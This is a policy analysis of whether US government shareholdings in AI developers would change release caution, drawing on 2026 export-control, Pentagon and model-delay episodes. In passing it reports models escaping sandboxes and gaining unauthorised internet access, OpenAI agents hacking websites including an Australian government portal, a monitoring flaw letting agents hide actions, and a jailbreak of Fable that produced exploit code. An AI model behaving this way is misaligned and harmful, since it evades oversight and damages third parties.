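A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have reasons both to slow the company down and to speed it up. Its choice would depend mostly on what the officials in charge believed about AI. The stake would add a financial reason to prefer speed, small at 5% and much larger at 50%.

### What private developers did in 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026 without the US government as a shareholder. A government owner would make them safer only if it wanted more caution than they had already shown.

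Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. In September the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

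OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

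Anthropic loosened its safety commitments but still slowed some of its work. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. But it kept Mythos, then its most capable model, from general release between February and June, and in August it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

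On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety and security work.

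Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. The post still concludes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

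The pauses were probably genuine, but they were short, and each company could end its own at any time. Some employees doubt that such restraint will last. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios investigation. Anthropic told Axios that it was prepared to delay models even at a commercial loss.

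### Harm to outsiders

The case for a cautious government owner rests on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If somebody uses a model to shut down a power grid, the developer's shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the people who lost electricity bear the remaining losses.

When an AI model causes serious harm, the government pays for the emergency response, collects less tax from businesses that had to close, and risks losing the victims' votes at the next election. Unlike the company's other owners, a government therefore has these reasons to delay a dangerous model.

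Sanders relies on this argument when he says the public must be able to slow AI down. The commission in his bill could accept a lower share price in exchange for a safer release, because it would not have to maximise returns.

However, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders understates what such a decision would cost the public. It claims that if AI companies fell in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", but a fund that owned half the shares would bear half the loss. The government would have paid nothing for those shares, but residents would be receiving yearly payments from them. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sanders wrote in his op-ed that the benefits to Americans would grow as the companies grew. A commission that wanted those payments to rise would have a reason to let the companies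 move quickly.

A government shareholder may also ignore harm to people in other countries. OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The US government might overlook such harm if it owned shares, because Australians don't vote in American elections and the US Treasury would not pay to repair their systems.

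Some effects on outsiders are beneficial. A better model might help the armed forces or speed up medical research, and the developer would collect only part of the value. If it thought the danger was small, a government that took every outsider into account could reasonably want a faster release than private shareholders do.

### Shareholder and regulator

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, told the news outlet NOTUS that "the government would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", which she said created substantial conflicts of interest (quoted in WinBuzzer, *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO*).

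The conflict would be sharpest when officials decided whether to allow a model's release. In July the White House was still considering when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. Officials who ordered a delay would reduce the value of their own government's shares.

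The Cato Institute (2026) argues that regulators might also hesitate to enforce rules that could lower a state-backed company's valuation. Cato opposes state ownership on principle, but the American utilities study partly supports its argument, since regulators were less likely to fine public facilities than private ones.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End*, an AI developer could find it cheaper to give the government a small equity stake than to face punitive regulation or an antitrust case. The article warns that a government that owns part of the company may become less willing to investigate it or make it liable for its products. The threat of regulation and lawsuits is probably one reason private developers slow down at all. If a gift of 5% of the shares weakened that threat, the company could become less cautious without the government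 ever asking for speed.

The article proposes firewalls between the officials who manage the government's shares, those who buy the company's products and those who enforce the rules. A firewall would help most if the regulators did not answer to the people managing the shares. Britain's attempt to keep ministers away from its rescued banks shows that this separation is hard to maintain when ministers want something from the company.

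### What a delay would cost the Treasury

The government already has a financial interest in every profitable American developer, because it taxes their profits at 21%. To see how much a stake would add, suppose a developer is worth $1,500 billion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offer price according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Suppose also that delaying a model lowers that value by 2%, or $30 billion, and that the whole fall reflects lower future profits taxed at the full rate.

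Shareholders value a company by the profits left after tax, so a $30 billion loss to the developer after tax is a loss of about $38 billion before tax ($30 billion divided by 0.79). The Treasury would have collected 21% of that, or about $8.0 billion. If it also owns 5% of the shares, it loses another $1.5 billion, for a total of $9.5 billion. If it owns half, it loses another $15 billion, for a total of $23 billion.

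In general, if the company's value falls by L, the tax rate is t and the government's stake is s, then

Treasury's loss = L × [t / (1 − t) + s]

With a tax rate of 21%, the first term in the brackets is about 0.27. A 5% stake therefore adds less than a fifth to the interest the government already has, while a 50% stake nearly triples it.

A government that cared only about its own revenue would delay the model if the expected damage to public finances was larger than its loss from the delay. Most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people, so the total expected damage would have to be much larger than that loss. The table assumes that a quarter of any damage falls on public finances.

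| Government's stake | Treasury's loss from a delay | Total expected harm needed for a delay, if officials count only public finances | Total expected harm needed for a delay, if officials count all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0 billion | $32 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 5% | $9.5 billion | $38 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 50% | $23 billion | $92 billion | $23 billion |

Now suppose that releasing the model immediately carries a 3% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage, and that a delay would remove this risk. The expected harm is $60 billion. If courts would make the developer pay a tenth of the damage, its expected liability is $6 billion. This is well below the cost of waiting, so a company that cared only about profit would release the model.

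Public finances would bear $15 billion of the $60 billion in expected harm. Officials who thought only of revenue would want to delay the release if the government owned none or 5% of the shares, but would want to go ahead if it owned half. On these assumptions, the larger stake makes the government less careful. Officials who counted all the harm would want a delay at all three levels of ownership.

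A 5% stake changes whether the government would prefer a delay only when the expected damage to public finances is between $8.0 billion and $9.5 billion. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely. Raising the chance of the accident from 3% to 4% would add $5 billion to the expected damage, more than three times what the stake adds to the cost of a delay. Officials' beliefs about the risk therefore matter much more than the 5% stake.

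The last column of the table still leaves out losses to private investors and to customers who have to wait for the model. If the government counted those as well, the size of its stake would no longer affect the result, because moving shares from investors to the public changes who bears the losses from a delay but not the total.

If other American developers won the delayed company's customers, they would pay tax on the extra profits, and the Treasury might lose almost no tax overall. It would still lose the same $1.5 billion on a 5% stake in the delayed company, and that loss would then be nearly its only financial reason to oppose the delay.

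### A loss that voters can see

Politicians may care more about $1.5 billion in share losses than about $8.0 billion in lost tax. The tax would be lost over many years, in forecasts that few people read, whereas a listed company's share price falls immediately. Trump has already treated the Intel shares as a personal success, saying he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A president who boasts about a rising share price has a reason to avoid decisions that would lower it.

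Public payments would add little to this pressure after a single delay. If a fund owned 5% of the developer and paid out 5% of its own value each year, a $1.5 billion loss to the fund would cut its yearly payments by $75 million, or about 22 cents a person. If the fund owned half the shares, the same delay would cut payments by about $2.20 a person. A long slowdown across the whole industry would be harder for politicians to defend. If it lowered the value of every company in the Sanders fund by a fifth, the promised yearly payment of just over $1,000 would fall by about $200.

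The assumed 2% loss could also be wrong, and a delay could even raise the company's value. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. With roughly 18 billion shares, the company gained around $260 billion in value, and a 5% stake would have gained about $13 billion. An official who looked only at that day's share price would have had no reason to object to the delay.

However, the jump is weak evidence that investors like delays. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about a delay a month earlier, in the prospectus. Amodei's essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, which investors may have welcomed. Still, a short delay does not always frighten shareholders, so officials who owned shares would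 not always want to prevent one.

### Safety work that a contract cannot specify

The calculation treats a delay as a single decision that officials can see, but much of a developer's safety work consists of small choices hidden from them. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed a theory for this kind of problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They used it to analyse when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company, with prisons as their main example.

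A government can write a contract that requires a prison to feed its inmates and lock its doors, but it can't describe in advance every way a badly trained guard might mistreat a prisoner. A private contractor that hires cheaper guards keeps all the savings, while the prisoners suffer most of the harm. A public manager who makes the same cut has to get permission and keeps little of the money, so he has less reason to try.

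The same weak incentives discourage useful ideas. A private contractor who invents a better way to run the prison can refuse to use it until the government pays more. A public manager can ask for a reward too, but the government may be able to replace him and keep most of the idea.

Two invented cases show how this would apply to a developer's safety tests:

- **Cutting a test.** The developer could drop a test and save $100 million, but this would add $300 million of expected harm to the public. A private manager who keeps the savings drops it. A public manager needs the government's approval and does not get it, because the public would lose $200 million overall.
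- **Inventing a test.** A new test would be worth $300 million to the public and cost $100 million to develop. If a private manager and the government split the value equally, he gets $150 million and develops it. A public manager gets less. If the government could obtain 60% of the value without him, they would bargain over only the remaining $120 million, and his half would be $60 million. He does not develop it.

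Hart and his colleagues conclude that public ownership makes most sense when cost-cutting could do serious harm that a contract can't prevent and when new ideas matter little. Private ownership makes more sense when innovation is important and contracts or competition can protect quality. They consider the case for public control fairly strong for maximum-security prisons and weak for rubbish collection.

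Frontier AI partly fits both descriptions, so the theory does not settle which form of ownership suits it better. Careless testing could do severe harm, which favours public control. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so developers also need new ideas, which favours private ownership.

A list of required tests would not be enough. A law can require a developer to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it is much harder to require testers to be imaginative or to follow up a strange result in the week before a launch. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since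 fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. A company with that flaw could have complied with a rule requiring it to monitor its agents.

The reviewers found the flaw at a private company, so outside experts with good access can improve some of the work that rules cannot describe, even without state ownership. Amodei has called for evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees, and for mandatory tests by the government or organisations it licenses.

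The theory also assumes that the government pays for better quality. Customers will pay an AI developer for a model that follows instructions reliably, but they have less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. Private ownership would therefore encourage innovation in reliability more than in such tests, unless regulators or courts made the tests profitable too.

A passive 5% stake would barely change these incentives. The same managers would make the decisions, and private shareholders would keep 95% of the savings from skipping a test. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns in *AI Brought to You by the Feds* that a government shareholder could reduce innovation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory supports that warning for a company the government controls, but gives little reason to expect a 5% stake to have that effect. Even a 50% stake might leave these incentives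 largely unchanged if executives still received much of their pay in stock.

### What the Trump administration wants

In this theory, public control improves safety only if the government wants more safety. Trump has repeatedly rejected slowing AI down. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to pace its development, and Altman and Musk backed him. Two days later, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Trump's reply that whoever wins with AI wins. He also said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

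Trump's main reason for opposing an AI slowdown is competition with China, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump and his allies also regard the AI companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good". He accepted that it had some bad elements needing careful management, but said he would oppose anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

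He does accept some restrictions. Shortly before that speech, his Commerce Department had told data centre operators in five countries to get a licence before supplying advanced American AI chips to customers there, to keep the computing power from China. The administration has also delayed some releases by American developers. It seems to object less to limits it sets itself for security reasons than to a general slowdown.

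If this administration owned 5% of OpenAI, it would probably favour speed in most cases, as it already does without shares. Axios observed that a financial interest in the companies' growth would fit the administration's existing policy. A stake might matter more under a president who was undecided about the risks, since concern for the share price could then influence a close decision.

The shares would also outlast the administration that acquired them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could use the shares' votes to ask a developer to slow down.

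## What would shares add to the power Washington already has over releases and uses?

In 2026 the US government delayed one American AI model and forced two others offline without owning any shares in their developers. It also cut Anthropic off from military work and helped return Nvidia's chief executive to his job. A passive 5% stake would probably have changed none of these results, but a golden share or half the seats on a board could have changed some, depending on the rights attached.

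### A voluntary review

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners.

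The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models, so a developer could skip the review without breaking the order. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model good at biology but bad at hacking would fall outside the review.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

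The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic considered the findings minor and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code.

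At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. It had often sent such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

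The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered all foreign nationals but cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Fable's users also receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote use. Members would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use.

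Another company sued over the letter on 23 June, but Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

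Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Lutnick also called Sam Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval, sources told Tom's Hardware.

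OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that the company sent officials the names of possible customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default".

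The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it widely on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

No law required OpenAI to wait, but Anthropic had just lost access to two models within hours of a letter, and OpenAI could expect a similar letter if it refused. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

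### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military use concerned Anthropic's limits on how customers use its models rather than the release of a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

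In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began to remove Claude from its systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that one designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful. The law behind the designation defines such a risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems, and she found no adequate case that Anthropic was one. She also found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism.

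The company lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The other law covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system and does not require malice, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media. The majority said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

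The ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The company kept both limits throughout despite the Pentagon's pressure, but lost the department as a customer.

### Nvidia's chief executive

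In November 2026 Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct, ruled out his return and began looking for a replacement. Less than two weeks later, on 23 November, it reinstated him, allegedly after intense White House lobbying, according to Mint. Trump told CNBC that he "felt very strongly about it" and that the country needed Huang to keep its lead over China.

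The government owned no Nvidia shares, and a president has no legal power to choose a private company's chief executive. But Nvidia needs export licences to sell its advanced chips in China, which gives its directors a strong reason to listen to the White House. Nobody outside the boardroom can tell how much the lobbying mattered, because investors and customers may also have wanted Huang back.

Trump began talking publicly about a stake only after the board had reversed itself. CBS News reported that he personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, so a government purchase that raised the price would also benefit him. The White House said outside institutions manage his investments independently and denied that its efforts for Huang were a conflict of interest.

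### The same cases with shares

The table shows how the outcomes might have differed if the government had already owned shares in the company involved. The golden share is assumed to cover the decision in dispute.

| Case | Passive 5% stake | Golden share | Half the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | No change | Could have stopped the launch; a recall would need a broader veto | Could have blocked a launch that needed board approval; could not order a recall alone |
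| GPT-5.6 | No change | Same delay, but binding | Same delay, if the launch needed board approval |
| Anthropic's military limits | No change | No direct change | A tie would leave the limits in place |
| Nvidia's chief executive | No change | Could have blocked his dismissal | Could have blocked his dismissal |

A 5% stake in Anthropic would have given officials little financial reason to hold back. Even if the company's whole $200 million Pentagon contract had been profit, losing it would have cost a 5% owner only $10 million.

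A veto over launches might not have helped with Fable. The government helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But officials learned about Amazon's technique only after the model was on sale, so they would have needed the power to withdraw a model already in use. The export letter gave them that power in practice.

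The military dispute is the hardest to resolve with a veto, because a veto could stop Anthropic from adding new limits but not make it drop those it already had. If half the directors represented the government, they could refuse to approve a budget until the others gave way, though this might damage the company and drive away its engineers.

It also matters which part of the government controls the shares. The privacy and AI safety members of the commission proposed in the Sanders bill might well have supported Anthropic's limits in its dispute with the Pentagon.

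### Earlier information

Washington already gets early information about new models. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded pre-release access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell it about serious ways to bypass their safeguards.

These promises cover finished or nearly finished models. A government director would also see what the company planned to train next, how much computing it gave to safety and which projects it meant to cancel. That could alert the government to a problem months before there was a model to test. However, the director would owe a duty to the company and would probably need its agreement before passing confidential plans to a regulator.

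A 5% stake without a board seat gives no right to this information, though a developer might offer officials regular meetings, as Intel does. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the department regularly in the summer of 2026. A law requiring every frontier developer to report its training plans would give the government more information than a small shareholding, and would cover companies that never gave up shares.

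### Action without a finding or a court

When the government restricts a company by law, it usually has to show that the law applies. Lin could overturn the first Pentagon designation because the statute defined what counted as a risk. A golden share would let officials block a listed decision without proving that a model was dangerous. If the company sued, the court would mainly decide whether the decision was on the list, not whether officials had a good reason to block it. At U.S. Steel, the government stopped a decision just by threatening to use its veto.

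The Constitution would probably still bar officials from using the government's shares to punish a company for criticising them. But the company would find it hard to prove that they had done so if the agreement let the government refuse consent without giving a reason.

A veto would also cover American users, to whom export controls do not directly apply. Anthropic cut off its American customers in June only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality, they could keep serving Americans under a similar letter, but not under a veto of the whole release.

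But the government delayed GPT-5.6 without any finding or veto, because OpenAI chose to cooperate. A golden share would therefore matter most if a developer refused to cooperate, or if a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export. A passive 5% stake would not give the government a veto in either case.

### Research and customers

The government has much less power to make a developer do something than to stop it from doing something. It can restrict a model's export or refuse to buy it, but neither power lets it order Anthropic to research autonomous weapons or accept a particular customer. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill some government orders before others, but it is far from clear that this could force a developer to drop its limits on how its models are used.

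Control of a board would fill more of this gap than any other form of ownership. A majority of directors could replace the chief executive, move computing power from consumer products to military work and rewrite the rules for customers. Exactly half could only block such changes. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the government would also have to change the arrangements that let a trust and a nonprofit choose most or all of the directors.

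Washington has obtained some commitments without owning shares. When the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic promised to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and to provide a significant amount of computing for government testing and research. This was an easy concession because the promise concerns AI security, which Anthropic already wanted to study. Its refusal to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance better shows what the government cannot get through its existing powers.

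### Shares in return for gentler treatment

A stake could also weaken the government's control. Anthropic had to improve its safeguards and accept more monitoring to get Fable back on sale. If it could have offered 5% of its shares instead, the public would have received money and the model might not have changed. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

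Nvidia and AMD, two American chipmakers, have already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold in China in return for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The government had restricted these exports for national security reasons. The payment does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese army, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

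The timing of OpenAI's offer could raise a similar suspicion. The *Financial Times* reported the 5% talks on 2 July, six days after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 and one day after Fable came back.

However, the delay can't have prompted the idea, because Altman had first suggested a government stake more than a year earlier, though it may have made the idea more attractive to OpenAI. His proposal also asked every leading developer to contribute, which would give OpenAI no obvious advantage over the others, and he had discussed it with Sanders, who was in no position to approve a release.

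There is also no clear sign that the offer sped up the release. In a memo on 25 June, Altman told employees he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a couple of weeks later, and the company did so exactly two weeks later. But the talks about shares began before the newspaper reported them, so they could have influenced officials earlier.

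## What would a stake in one developer do to its rivals?

If the government took 5% of OpenAI and no shares in any other developer, it would gain a little each time OpenAI won a customer from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Officials could favour OpenAI in contracts and approvals, and banks might lend to it at lower rates. Some foreign buyers would trust it less, which would help its rivals. A larger stake with real voting power could hurt rivals more, because OpenAI might sell more, at lower prices, than a company run only for profit.

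### Contracts, approvals and customers

When a government awards a contract to a company it partly owns, its share of the profit offsets some of the price. Suppose a rival bids $100 million for a federal contract that would cost OpenAI $80 million to fulfil. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, OpenAI could bid about $101 million and still cost the government no more than the rival. If the government owned half, OpenAI could bid $120 million.

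The government therefore has very little financial reason to favour OpenAI if it holds a 5% stake, but a serious one if it holds 50%. Losing bidders can challenge a federal award before the Government Accountability Office or in court, which makes open favouritism risky. They would find it harder to prove that officials had written the requirements with OpenAI's product in mind.

Federal contracts are also a small part of a frontier developer's income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and its whole $200 million Pentagon contract was worth about 1% of that.

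Delays to new models could cost a rival more. If officials held up Anthropic's next model for four weeks and the company lost 5% of its sales in that time, it would lose about $260 million at its third-quarter sales rate. In an informal review with no published timetable, officials could cause such a delay without refusing permission, by looking at OpenAI's model first.

David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a stake would hurt competition between developers by giving one of them "a government stamp of approval". Cautious customers such as banks and hospitals might plausibly take government ownership as a sign that a supplier will last.

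Officials could also steer private customers towards OpenAI, as Lutnick did for Intel. AI developers have far more customers than a chip factory does. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Lutnick's department could contact many of those 250, though not all 12,000. If ten of the 250 switched to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose at least $100 million a year.

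Pressure on the cloud companies could do more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. However, all three take a fee on each sale and own Anthropic shares, so they have good reasons to keep selling Claude.

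### Cheaper borrowing

An implicit guarantee is investors' belief that the state would rescue a company, though it has not promised to. The best-known American cases are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy home loans from banks. Before 2008, private shareholders owned both, and the government said it did not guarantee their debts, but lenders assumed it would pay anyway.

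The Congressional Budget Office, in *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs* (2001), estimated that this belief cut the interest rate on the two companies' debt by 0.41 percentage points. Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore reached a similar figure in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005). He also estimated that mortgage rates were only about 0.07 points lower as a result, so shareholders kept much of the benefit. The lenders were proved right when the government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion.

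Rivals could hardly compete with Fannie and Freddie on these terms. Both companies made much of their money by borrowing to hold mortgages, and 0.4 points was a large part of the margin in that business. Interest matters less to an AI developer, which spends most of its money on computing and staff. If OpenAI borrowed $100 billion at a rate 0.4 points lower, it would save $400 million a year. That is 0.8% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue it reported to investors in October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

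But OpenAI is a riskier borrower than Fannie Mae was, so a guarantee could be worth more to it. Let S be the extra interest that lenders demand to cover the risk of default, and let g be the chance, in their view, that the government would repay them in full. The guarantee then saves the company roughly

g × S

If S is 4 percentage points and lenders put the chance of a rescue at 10%, OpenAI saves 0.4 percentage points. If they put it at 50%, OpenAI saves 2 points, or $2 billion a year on the same $100 billion. It could spend that money on lower prices or more computing power, and its rivals would have to match it without the subsidy.

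A 5% stake probably would not raise g by much. The government owned no ordinary shares in Fannie and Freddie before it rescued them. It stepped in because their failure could have stopped much of the country's mortgage lending. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI and argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place.

A president who had boasted about the government's OpenAI shares would find it embarrassing to let the company collapse, though he might do it anyway. Trump considered bailing out Spirit Airlines but did not, as Rebecca Patterson recalled on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Political pressure to rescue OpenAI would be much stronger if the government owned half of the company and voters received yearly payments from the shares.

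### A signal to investors

Sebastian Mallaby, Patterson's co-host, thinks OpenAI's offer of shares was aimed at investors. He argued that the company was losing money and that Sam Altman wanted to show the market that Washington was on his side. With the government as its "chief salesperson", OpenAI could expect enough business to survive, and investors would have more reason to buy its shares when it went public. Patterson was less convinced that OpenAI was short of money, because it could still raise plenty of capital.

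On Mallaby's reading, OpenAI's owners could give away shares and still end up richer. If they give up 5% of the company, they break even when its value rises by about 5.3% (0.95 × 1.053 ≈ 1), or about $45 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. Investors who expected years of federal help might well add that much to the price.

How much rivals would lose depends on why OpenAI's value rose. If investors expected officials to take customers away from Anthropic, Anthropic's shares should fall. If investors only thought OpenAI was less likely to run out of money, its rivals would mainly lose the chance to gain its customers if it failed.

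Later events partly weaken Mallaby's argument that OpenAI was in financial trouble. He said that it had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. By October OpenAI was telling investors that its annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers. Those were OpenAI's own figures, given to people it wanted money from. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*, so a deal with the government could still affect the listing price.

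OpenAI's offer to the government did not stop investors from backing a rival. Four months after the offer became known, Anthropic raised $107.3 billion through its listing and a private placement. A PitchBook analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. This is a weak test of how a government stake would affect rivals, because the government had not accepted the offer and investors may have doubted that it would.

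### Foreign buyers

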